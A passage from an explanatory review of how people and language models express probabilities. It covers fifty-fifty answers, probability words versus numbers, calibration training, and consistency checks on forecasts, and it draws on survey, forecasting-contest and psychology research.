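| By the month | 1.8 | 36.9 | 3.0 | 63.8 |

The simulated figures in the top row are close to what chance alone would produce. Even if the 200 personas had no stable differences, their averages over 13 months would differ by chance, which would explain about 5 percent of the variation for inflation and 3 percent for house prices. Each person in the comparison answered at least five times, so chance could explain at most about 20 percent of the variation in their answers. Some people in the real survey are consistently more optimistic or pessimistic than others, while the simulated answers are more like those of a single forecaster whose views change each month. Rillo found similar results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

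These were forecasts of a rate, not answers to percent-chance questions, so they can't show whether simulated respondents pile up at 50. But they give a reason to doubt it, because a panel without stable individual differences is unlikely to contain the lasting rounding habits of real respondents. If the model answered 50 for most personas, the answers would still cluster there, but the cluster would come from one shared response rather than from a minority of unsure people.

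The survey's percent-chance question about stock prices would be a better test. A researcher could put it to the same personas every month and compare the share of answers that are exactly 50 with the share in the real data. The researcher could also check whether the personas who answer 50 have less education than the others, as survey research would lead us to expect.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

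Much of the disagreement arises because Kamath and colleagues compare models with people, while Alur and colleagues compare them with outcomes. Suppose people give a group of events an average probability of 70 percent, a model gives 85 percent, and 95 percent of the events happen. The model's estimate is more extreme than people's but still too close to 50 percent. The findings from the ProbCOPA ratings and the AIA forecasts can therefore both be right, but this difference in comparison would not explain why other researchers find model forecasts too extreme.

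Training on human feedback is a poor explanation by itself. Developers use it on nearly all chat models, so if this training pulled every probability toward 50, the models that rated ProbCOPA should have used the middle of the scale more than they did.

Comparing a model before and after training on outcomes shows the effect of training more directly. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events. They rewarded each forecast according to what happened, using a different scoring rule for each version, such as the Brier score or the logarithmic score. On 965 new questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.110 for the original model to between 0.043 and 0.095 for the trained versions. The trained versions also gave many more low probabilities.

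That shift would be expected if the original model had been hedging, but also if it had been too ready to predict that events would happen, since only 28.5 percent of them did. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to check whether training also raised the high forecasts. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the original model had already been through all its earlier training. That would require forecasts from the same model just before and just after the feedback stage, with the same prompt.

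Prompts could also matter, because forecasting prompts give different advice about uncertainty. Turtel and colleagues tell the model to "widen uncertainty" when the context is insufficient, which encourages answers closer to 50 percent. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting agents, tells the model "You must commit" and rules out "Uncertain" as an answer. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. An uninformed model that follows this advice should move toward the outcome that requires no change, which for many questions means a low number instead of 50.

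None of these projects compared its wording with the others' on the same questions, so the size of the wording's effect is unknown. Alur and colleagues say that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging in their system. For a fair test, researchers could give one model the same questions with and without relevant news, under both the "widen uncertainty" and the "must commit" instructions, and count the answers of exactly 50 percent in each of the four conditions.

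### How models compare with professional forecasters

The best forecasting systems now do about as well as professionals, however they use the middle of the scale. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935).

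| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took the top four places on the summer leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The bots also vary widely in quality, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

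These results are little help in judging how often a single reply is 50 percent. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of the ten bots' forecasts. If four bots answer 50 and the other six give 80 or more, the team's forecast is still at least 80. Many bots also combine several replies before submitting a forecast. A system can therefore forecast very well even if the model inside it sometimes answers 50 for lack of a better estimate.

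### A follow-up question for models

A researcher could put the Health and Retirement Study's follow-up question to a model, asking whether the two outcomes are equally likely or the model is unsure about the chances. Asking this after every answer would be better, since answers other than 50 can also be uninformative. The researcher should also vary the order of the two options, in case the model tends to choose whichever comes first.

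The model's reply would also be just text, so it needs checking against the model's behaviour. The best check is to supply new evidence and see how much the probability changes. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance of heads for a coin described as fair, and a 50 percent chance that one invented tennis player will beat another. We then tell the model that the coin landed heads in eight of its last ten tosses, and that the first player won eight of the last ten matches between the two. The probability of heads should hardly change, but the first player's probability of winning should rise a lot.

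A Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of an unknown probability is, makes this precise. If the distribution is symmetric, with both parameters equal to α, the starting answer is 50 percent whatever α is. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the answer should be

$$\frac{\alpha+k}{2\alpha+n}$$

With α = 1, which makes every probability equally plausible, eight successes in ten raise the answer from 50 to 75 percent. With α = 100, which describes someone nearly certain that the odds are even, the answer rises only to 51 percent. Both start at 50 percent, so we can tell them apart only by how much the answer changes with evidence.

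The test should also include events that are obviously rare, such as a fictional 30-year-old dying within a year. An answer of 50 percent to that question would be a clear case of the fifty-fifty response.

In the closest existing study, Dai and colleagues asked models for a forecast and then for their confidence in it. This confidence was a poor guide to the forecasts' error, as measured by Brier scores. They also asked the same question several times, and the variation in a model's forecasts was a better guide to error, although it was less useful when the variation was high.

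The comparison can't distinguish even odds from ignorance, however, because an answer of 50 always has a squared error of 0.25. A model that answers 50 because it is sure a coin is fair gets the same score as one that answers 50 because it knows nothing about a tennis match. If the first model correctly reported high confidence in its answer, that would even count as evidence against its confidence reports.

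Forecasts from better-informed people would be a better comparison. They should cluster around 50 on questions where the model answers 50 and then responds that the outcomes are equally likely, and spread over much of the scale where it responds that it is unsure. Dai and colleagues already have human forecasts for each of their Metaculus questions, so they could run this test by adding the follow-up question.

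## Probability words compared with numbers, in people and in models

Manski's objection to verbal answers is that people may mean different things by the same phrase. Word-to-number studies measure how serious this problem is by showing people a phrase such as "likely" and asking what number from 0 to 100 it stands for. The answers show whether people agree on what the phrase means, but not whether their forecasts are accurate. A forecaster may use "likely" to mean about 70 percent, as most listeners would expect, and still be wrong about which events have that chance. Chatbots also usually express uncertainty in words, so researchers have begun asking models the same question.

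### What people mean by "likely" and "possible"

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average numerical answers from 20 studies, which together covered 52 probability expressions. Most respondents were students, doctors, other medical workers or science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, although the instructions and contexts varied.

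Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" or a negative such as "un-" produces a phrase roughly half as far from its end of the scale as the original was from its own. If "likely" means 70 percent, which is 30 points below 100, then "very likely" is 15 points below 100, at 85 percent, and "unlikely" is 15 points above 0. "Very unlikely" is half as far from 0 as "unlikely", at 7.5 percent. "Unlikely" is therefore further from 50 than "likely" is. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, report the same asymmetry for most such pairs. They also asked which words suit a given number, and the results agreed closely with those from asking which number suits a given word.

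"Possible" was an exception because it had distinct meanings for different people. Some put it near 0 percent, probably meaning that the event can't be ruled out, and others put it near 50, so the average of 37 percent describes few of them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, gives a range of 17 to 89 percent for the word. People also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common.

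People interpret negative probability words less consistently than positive ones. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. The standard deviation of the answers was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, so they get less practice at judging unlikely ones. Some respondents may also have given the chance that the event would *not* happen. If one person in twenty answered 80 for "unlikely" while the rest averaged 20, that alone would raise a standard deviation of 13 to about 18.

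### Printing the number beside the word

Some organisations publish official definitions of their probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "likely" as above 66 percent and "very likely" as above 90 percent. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers of its reports understand the words this way. In one of their studies, as summarised by Wintle and colleagues, readers' best guesses fell within the official range 21 percent of the time with no guide, 19 percent with the definitions in a separate table, and 30 percent with the range beside the word. A later replication in 24 countries also found that putting the number beside the word worked better.

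Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the definitions of the American intelligence agencies. Each participant gave a lowest, best and highest number for each sentence.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range (%) | Best guesses within the range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32 | 59 |
| Link to a table | 39 | 64 |
| Range shown when the mouse is over the word | 40 | 65 |
| Range in brackets beside the word | 66 | 82 |

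Only 47 percent of the people with a link to the table opened it, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. Even among these people, the average overlap was 44 percent.

A probability word may be unnecessary when the number is given. Mandel and Irwin tested words, numerical ranges and both together, using NATO's definitions, in which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent. Participants' best guesses fell within the official range 40 percent of the time when they saw only the word, and 69 percent of the time when they saw the range, with or without the word. With words alone, the median answer was close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely." The scenario may have contributed, because the forecast was that half of a group of civilians would survive (or die), and "half" could have suggested 50.

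### Eleven words and nineteen models

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 11 of these expressions to 19 models, ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times per expression for a whole number from 0 to 100, and compared the averages with those of Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 in models and 37 in people. The models' answers also differed most from one another for this word.

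Petridis and colleagues then added the averages for pairs of opposites. The third column of the table shows the halving rule's predictions if "likely" and "probable" both mean 70 percent.

| Pair | People | Halving rule | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely + unlikely | 85 | 85 | 95.7 |
| Probable + improbable | 84 | 85 | 91.3 |
| Very likely + very unlikely | 93 | 92.5 | 95.7 |

The rule fits the human sums closely, but Mosteller and Youtz derived it from the same studies, so the fit is not independent evidence for it.

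Petridis and colleagues treat a sum of 100 as the ideal. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add to 100, but the numbers assigned to a pair of words such as "likely" and "unlikely" don't have to, because someone can reasonably call a 45 percent chance neither. The models' higher sums therefore show that they differ from these people, but not that they reason better.

The models may not differ from people in general. When Wintle and colleagues asked about the words without any context, "unlikely" averaged 22 and "likely" 75, which sum to 97. Many of those participants had already seen official definitions, but Wintle and colleagues found no significant sign that this had influenced their answers. For "possible", the human average is 37, 42 or 46, depending on the collection, so the gap between people and models could be as small as 5 points.

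Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" will imagine a lower risk than the model meant. How well their results support this warning depends on which human averages are used. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" are, on average, about 5 points higher than people's by their benchmark, but almost the same by the newer human figures.

The prompt may also have caused some errors. It asked for the probability of "the event described by the word", but a word such as "certain" doesn't describe an event. When Petridis and colleagues also asked for an explanation, most models' answers became more consistent, but a few were badly wrong. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent, after discussing how rarely the prompt's own text would occur in ordinary writing.

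### From number to word and back

The warning about side effects also assumes that a model matches words to the same probabilities when writing as when reading. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number, such as 43, and asked for the word or short phrase that best described that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 43 became "possible" and "possible" became 50, the error was 7 points. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

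Some error is unavoidable if a model has only a few phrases. Suppose that only *k* different numbers ever come back, and that the starting numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each returned number then covers one stretch of the scale. If a stretch is *w* points wide and the returned number is in its middle, the error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *w*/2, so it averages *w*/4. With *k* equal stretches, *w* is 100/*k*, and the average error is

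$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k}=\frac{25}{k}$$

Unequal stretches can't do better. A starting number falls in a stretch of width *w<sub>i</sub>* with probability *w<sub>i</sub>*/100, which makes the average error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{w_i}{100}\cdot\frac{w_i}{4}=\frac{1}{400}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i^2$$

Since the widths must add to 100, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal.

For example, a model with four values does best with 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, which give an average error of 6.25 points. With the more familiar values 25, 50, 75 and 95, the average error is about 7.4. A model that answers 50 every time has *k* = 1 and an average error of 25. The table compares this minimum with the results for eight of the models.

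| Model | Different values returned (*k*) | 25/*k* | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The larger models were fairly consistent. Four small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 14B and Mistral 7B) did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. Petridis and colleagues could not show that the number Mistral 7B returned depended on the starting number.

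The minimum is less useful for judging erratic models. Petridis and colleagues set *k* to the number of different values returned across all trips, so a model that converts the same phrase to different numbers gets a higher *k* and a lower minimum. That may be why Gemma 4 8B has one of the lowest minimums and one of the largest errors. The test also used only 26 different starting numbers, so a model with 15 well-placed values could return more than half of them exactly. The true minimum is therefore probably below 25/*k*.

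A small error doesn't show that a model uses probability words as people do, because a model that called a 30 percent chance "likely" and then read "likely" as 30 percent would have no error.

### When the model has its own opinion

Probability words usually come attached to claims that readers may have opinions about. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether those opinions change how readers interpret the words. They gave 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the event was from the speaker's point of view.

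When readers had no way to know whether the claim was true, seven of the ten models matched the human answers better than a typical person did. This is partly because the models' answers varied less. Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same one, so always choosing the most popular answer gives the best possible score.

The study then used simple true and false statements, such as ones about the capital of Peru. The six best models gave the same probability words numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. People showed a much smaller difference. For "possible", the models' gap was 49.5 points. If all 14 expressions count equally, that one word accounts for about half of the average gap, and the other 13 average about 3.7 points. "Possible" tells the reader little about the speaker's probability, which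 may be why the models relied on their own estimates of whether the statement was true. In another test, with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models showed significant gaps, ranging from 5.9 to 17.3 points.

A small shift could be a sensible inference, since speakers often know something about their subject and may be more confident of true claims. But the people in the study also knew most of these facts, and their answers hardly changed. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones, but only on probability words without claims attached, so their results can't show whether the problem remains.

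This bias matters when researchers use one model, the judge, to convert another model's hedges into numbers. Suppose the other model writes "possible" in both right and wrong answers. If the judge detects the wrong answers, it may assign lower numbers to "possible" there. The hedges will then seem to predict errors, although the judge supplied the information.

### Learning what a model's words are worth

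A fixed table avoids this problem because it gives each phrase the same number regardless of the claim. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built such a table from earlier studies of people. Their table covers 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each, and puts "very likely" at 85 percent, "likely" at 66 and "unlikely" at 20.

Duan and colleagues told models to include such phrases in their answers to test questions. They looked up each phrase in the table, averaged the values if an answer had several, and checked whether answers with higher values were more often right. The values distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that wrong answers tended to have more confident wording.

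They then developed a method called VOCAL, which learns a separate table from a model's own record. Each phrase *i* has an adjustable value *c<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. For an answer *y*, *c<sub>y</sub>* is the average value of its phrases, and *z<sub>y</sub>* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method looks for the values that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\Big[z_y\ln c_y+(1-z_y)\ln(1-c_y)\Big]+\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2$$

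The first part is the logarithmic score, averaged over *N* answers. If each answer contains one phrase, this part is smallest when each phrase's value equals the share of answers containing it that are right. For a model that writes "likely" in 20 answers and gets 14 of them right, that value is 0.7.

The second part keeps the values of similar phrases close together, which is meant to help with rare phrases. The weight *W<sub>ij</sub>* measures how similar two phrases are, and γ sets how strongly their values are pulled together. Duan and colleagues measure similarity by shared three-item sequences, which for single words must mean three letters. By that measure, "likely" is closer to its opposite, "unlikely" (four of six sequences shared), than to its stronger form, "highly likely" (four of eleven).

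Duan and colleagues used 300 questions from each test to learn the table and 1,000 others to evaluate it. On GSM8K, the learned table raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6, and it also improved on the human table for other models and tests. The table below compares the learned table with the better of two scores computed from the token probabilities of a single answer.

| Test | Model | Token-based AUROC | Learned-table AUROC |
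|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (mathematics) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.567 | 0.715 |
| GSM-Hard (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| SciQ (science) | GPT-4o | 0.663 | 0.700 |
| SciQ (science) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.568 | 0.717 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.575 | 0.573 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.627 | 0.645 |

The comparison favours the learned table because it was learned from hundreds of answers already marked right or wrong, while the token-based scores need no such training. Still, a table learned from one model also worked on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ, so it must capture something that the models' hedges have in common.

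The individual values are much less trustworthy. In the table for GPT-4o on SciQ, the value for "very likely" is 0.355 and the value for "likely" is 0. Eight phrases share the value 0.355, including "because" and "can", which don't express confidence. In a table for GPT-3.5 on medical questions, the value for "most likely" is 1.000 and the value for "highly likely" is 0.008.

Small samples can easily produce such values. If a phrase appears once, in a wrong answer, the first part of the formula pushes its value toward 0. The evidence therefore doesn't support the title's suggestion that "very likely" means "uncertain" to a model. Even a well-estimated value would only show how often answers with that phrase are right, which depends on both the difficulty of the questions and how the model uses the phrase.

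### When to ask for words, numbers or both

An evaluation that scores probabilities against outcomes should ask for numbers, because the score for a word can depend on the table used to convert it to a number. If a model calls an event "very likely" and it happens, the squared error is 0.02 with the human table and 0.42 with the one learned for GPT-4o. However, numbers can't show how vague an estimate is. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people take round numbers as approximate, but a number such as 52 implies precision even if the estimate is vague.

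Words are the better choice when the aim is to test what users will read. The researcher should then convert the words to numbers using the averages people assign to them, since those reflect what a reader will understand, and should leave out "possible" or report it separately. The test should also resemble the real setting, because a model's role can change how it expresses uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six models in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms.

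Words lose fine distinctions, but the loss can be small if a model uses them consistently. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained a model to hedge with nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", according to how often its repeated answers agreed. On a scale where 1 means the hedges match the model's consistency perfectly and 0.5 means they are unrelated to it, the trained model scored 0.78 on one set of questions. A version that predicted a number instead of a phrase scored 0.81. This difference of 0.03 is about what the round-trip formula would predict, since nine evenly spaced values cause an average error of 25/9, or 2.8 points. On two other sets, the differences were 0.02 and 0.01.

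Asking for both a probability word and a number makes sense when a person will act on the answer and wants both, or when a researcher wants to check that the two agree. For that check, the researcher should ask for them in separate conversations. In a single reply, a model can fit the number to the word it has just written, so agreement shows little. The two answers may also conflict, so the researcher needs to decide beforehand which one to score. The number is usually the better choice because it needs no conversion.

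## How question wording changes the probability given

A researcher can also ask for a numerical probability twice, changing only how the question about the same belief is worded. If someone gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 55 percent chance of not winning, the two answers can't both be right. Researchers can run this check on the day of the forecast because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. Psychologists have run such tests on people since the 1970s, and computer scientists now run them on language models.

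### Listing the parts of an event

Suppose one group estimates the chance that a flight will be late, and another estimates the chances that it will be late because of weather, because of a technical fault, and for any other reason. The second group's three estimates should add up to the first group's estimate. In experiments of this kind they usually add up to more, and the excess grows with the number of parts. But when people estimate the chances of an event and its opposite, the two estimates add up to about 100 percent on average.

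Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the excess in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a support *s*, the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

If "late" has a support of 4 and "on time" a support of 6, people will give "late" a probability of 40 percent. Reading a list of possible causes of delay reminds them of evidence they had overlooked. If that raises the support for "late" to 6, their answer becomes 50 percent, although nothing about the flight has changed. Under this formula, the probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 100 percent. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) object that this is an extra assumption, because unpacking an event into its parts does not explain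 why the total is always 100 percent.

The best-known error of this family concerns conjunctions, events joined by "and". In 1983, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. In some versions of their experiment, more than 80 percent of people ranked it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first cannot be more probable than the second. Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". When later studies ruled out that reading, or asked people to bet, the error became less common but still occurred at rates of 10 to 50 percent.

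### Random error that looks like bias

Costello and Watts argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors when they consult their memory. In Costello and Watts's model, someone who wants to know how often it rains goes through *m* remembered days and counts the rainy ones. Each time, there is a small probability *d* of mistaking a rainy day for a dry one or the reverse. If the true share of rainy days in memory is *P*(*A*), the average estimate is

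$$(1-d)\,P(A)+d\,\big(1-P(A)\big)=P(A)+d\,\big(1-2P(A)\big)$$

With an error rate of *d* = 0.1, an event with a probability of 20 percent gets an average estimate of 26 percent, and one with a probability of 80 percent gets 74 percent. The errors don't cancel out because a rare event has many more non-cases to mistake for cases than cases to mistake for non-cases. This pulls estimates toward 50 percent even when no one is trying to hedge. An error rate of 0.25 would put the average estimate half as far from 50 percent as the true probability.

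The table applies the formula to some invented weather, again with *d* = 0.1.

| Event | Probability in memory (%) | Average estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Windy | 60 | 58 |
| Not windy | 40 | 42 |
| Rainy | 30 | 34 |
| Windy and rainy | 20 | 26 |
| Windy but not rainy | 40 | 42 |
| Windy or rainy (or both) | 70 | 66 |

"Windy and rainy" and "windy but not rainy" together make up "windy", yet their estimates add up to 68, while the estimate for "windy" is 58. In general, the estimates for *n* separate parts add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than the estimate for the whole. The estimates for "windy" and "not windy" still add up to 100, because one is too low by as much as the other is too high. Support theory was meant to explain both of these findings, and the model also produces them.

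It also produces conjunction errors, but only in individual answers, not on average. Suppose a person remembers 100 days, of which 10 were icy and 8 were both icy and windy. The person's counts average 18 for "icy" and 16.4 for "icy and windy", which is the right order, but each count varies by about 3 from one attempt to the next. If the errors in the two counts are independent, the count for "icy and windy" will exceed the count for "icy" about 31 percent of the time.

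The strongest test is a combination of four answers in which the noise should vanish:

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

By the rules of probability, this is always zero. The noisy answers should also give zero on average, because each includes one *d*, and the *d*s cancel when two answers are added and two subtracted. In the table, 58 + 34 − 26 − 66 = 0, although all four estimates are wrong.

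Costello and Watts computed this sum from 83 people's answers about 12 pairs of Irish weather events. About half of the "and" answers were higher than the answer for one of the two events alone, yet the sum averaged only 0.66 points on the 100-point scale. If people used a different mental shortcut for each kind of question, the biases would have had to cancel by chance. When Costello and Watts simulated the model, rounding the answers to the nearest 5 or 10 points barely changed the distribution of the sums.

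Their other experiment, with 66 students, supports the model less than they suggest. This time the sum averaged −3.9 points. A different combination that should also cancel, *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B* and not *A*) − *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and not *B*), averaged +3.8. Costello and Watts emphasise that the pooled average was almost exactly zero, but that result depends on which event is labelled A. Exchanging the labels reverses the sign of the second combination and leaves the sum unchanged, so the pooled average would have been about −3.9. That is still small compared with the errors in the individual answers.

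The students whose answers implied more noise also made more conjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of this correlation comes from how the two are measured, since a high answer to "cold and windy" raises both the noise estimate and the number of errors.

In its simplest form, the model can't explain the Linda experiment. It limits conjunction errors to 50 percent of answers and rules them out in average estimates, but participants in the Linda experiment made them even when separate groups ranked the two statements. Both limits disappear if people misread conjunctions ("and" events) more often than single events. With error rates of 0.15 for conjunctions and 0.1 for single events, a conjunction with a probability of 4 percent gets an average estimate of 17.8 percent, while a single event with a probability of 5 percent gets 14 percent.

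### Naming a date or naming a probability

Surveys can also ask when something will happen in two ways, by fixing a date and asking for the probability or by fixing a probability and asking for the date. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both forms to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system able to perceive and feel would exist. The table gives the median answers.

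| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance is 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which the chance is 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which the chance is 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

When the survey asked researchers for a probability for 2100, their median answer was 70 percent. When it asked for the year that matched a probability of 90 percent, their median answer was also 2100. The gap between the two question forms was even larger among the public. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two forms in the median forecasts (p = 0.882). That test mainly concerns the middle of each curve, while the answers conflict at the upper end.

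The conflict could arise because people who had to name a year could not answer "never". On a separate question, the researchers gave "never" an average chance of 29 percent and the public gave it 37 percent. Someone who gives "never" a 20 percent chance cannot name a year by which the event is 90 percent likely. The fixed-date form lets that person answer 80 percent or less for every year, so it is safer for events that may never happen.

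### Consistency checks on model forecasts

Researchers have turned the rules of probability into automatic tests for language models, and early models failed some simple ones. For example, their forecasts of sports records moved back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. The teenagers who thought they were more likely to die within a year than by age 20 made a similar mistake.

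In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) assembled ten checks, covering negations, paraphrases, "and", "or" and conditional questions. Their program generates related questions from one or two originals and puts each to the model separately. It measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. For example, a forecaster who gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on each, which pays a dollar if that party wins. A trader could sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar.

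In the actual measure, prices move as the trader buys and sells. For a probability *p* and a probability *q* for the negation, the guaranteed profit is

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

The measure is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Answers of 50 and 60 percent give 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 89 and 1 percent also add up to ten points away from 100, but they give 0.057 because the measure, like the logarithmic score, penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 100.

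Among forecasters built on eight models from 2024, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.85 for one measure on prediction-market questions and 0.49 for another on questions written from news articles. Several forecasters used the same model with different prompts, so there are few independent cases.

Making a model's answers more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to pass certain consistency checks. It did better on those checks but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. A model that always answered 50 percent would also pass every negation check, since its probabilities for an event and its negation would add up to 100 percent.

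*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* applies such checks to a newer model, GPT-5.1 with news search. For each ForecastBench question, another model wrote the negation, a nested series (such as winning by at least 1 percent and by at least 5 percent) and, where possible, a partition (three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen). GPT-5.1 answered each question separately.

For negations, the paper reports an average (*p* + *q* − 1)² of 0.0468. The square root is 0.216, so the root-mean-square gap between a pair's sum and 100 percent was 21.6 points. The next table converts the other figures in the same way. Market questions come from prediction markets, and dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics. "After training" refers to a small model that the researchers trained to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the forecasts together.

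| Distance from 100 percent (points) | Market questions | Dataset questions | Both, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negations, GPT-5.1 | 27.8 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Negations, after training | 8.8 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Partitions, GPT-5.1 | 34.6 | 57.2 | 47.3 |
| Partitions, after training | 15.8 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the error for a typical pair may be much smaller than 21.6 points. Suppose GPT-5.1 sometimes answered as if the word "not" were missing, and gave 3 percent both to an unlikely event and to its negation. If this happened in about one pair in nineteen and the rest were perfectly consistent, the average would still be 21.6 points. Squaring also removes the direction of the errors, so we can't tell from these figures whether the parts of a partition added up to too much, as people's estimates do.

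If all the inconsistency came from random differences between runs, averaging ten runs would remove 90 percent of the squared error. Averaging removed only 42 percent of the violations for negations and partitions combined, so random variation can account for a little under half of them. The rest must come from something that stays the same between runs, such as a difference in how GPT-5.1 responds to each wording.

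A simple adjustment can make forecasts consistent, but it doesn't identify which of them was wrong. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45. This brings both forecasts closer to the correct values if those are 50 and 40, but if they are 40 and 30, it makes the first forecast wrong. On the ForecastBench questions, such adjustments improved the Brier score by 2.8 percent, while the model trained to use the reasoning improved it by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, that model's improvement fell to 2.7 percent.

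### GPT-5 and people on the same conjunctions

Shortly before the 2020 American presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked people how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states and combinations of states. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 the same 78 questions 553 times. Each time, they gave the model the age, gender, education and home state of one original participant and told it to answer as if the result were unknown.

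| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" answers higher than the answer for at least one part (%) | 58.5 | 18.8 |
| "Or" answers lower than the answer for at least one part (%) | 57.5 | 18.7 |
| Two candidates in one state, average distance from 100 (points) | 24.8 | 0.004 |
| Four combinations for two states, average distance from 100 (points) | 125 | 0.1 |

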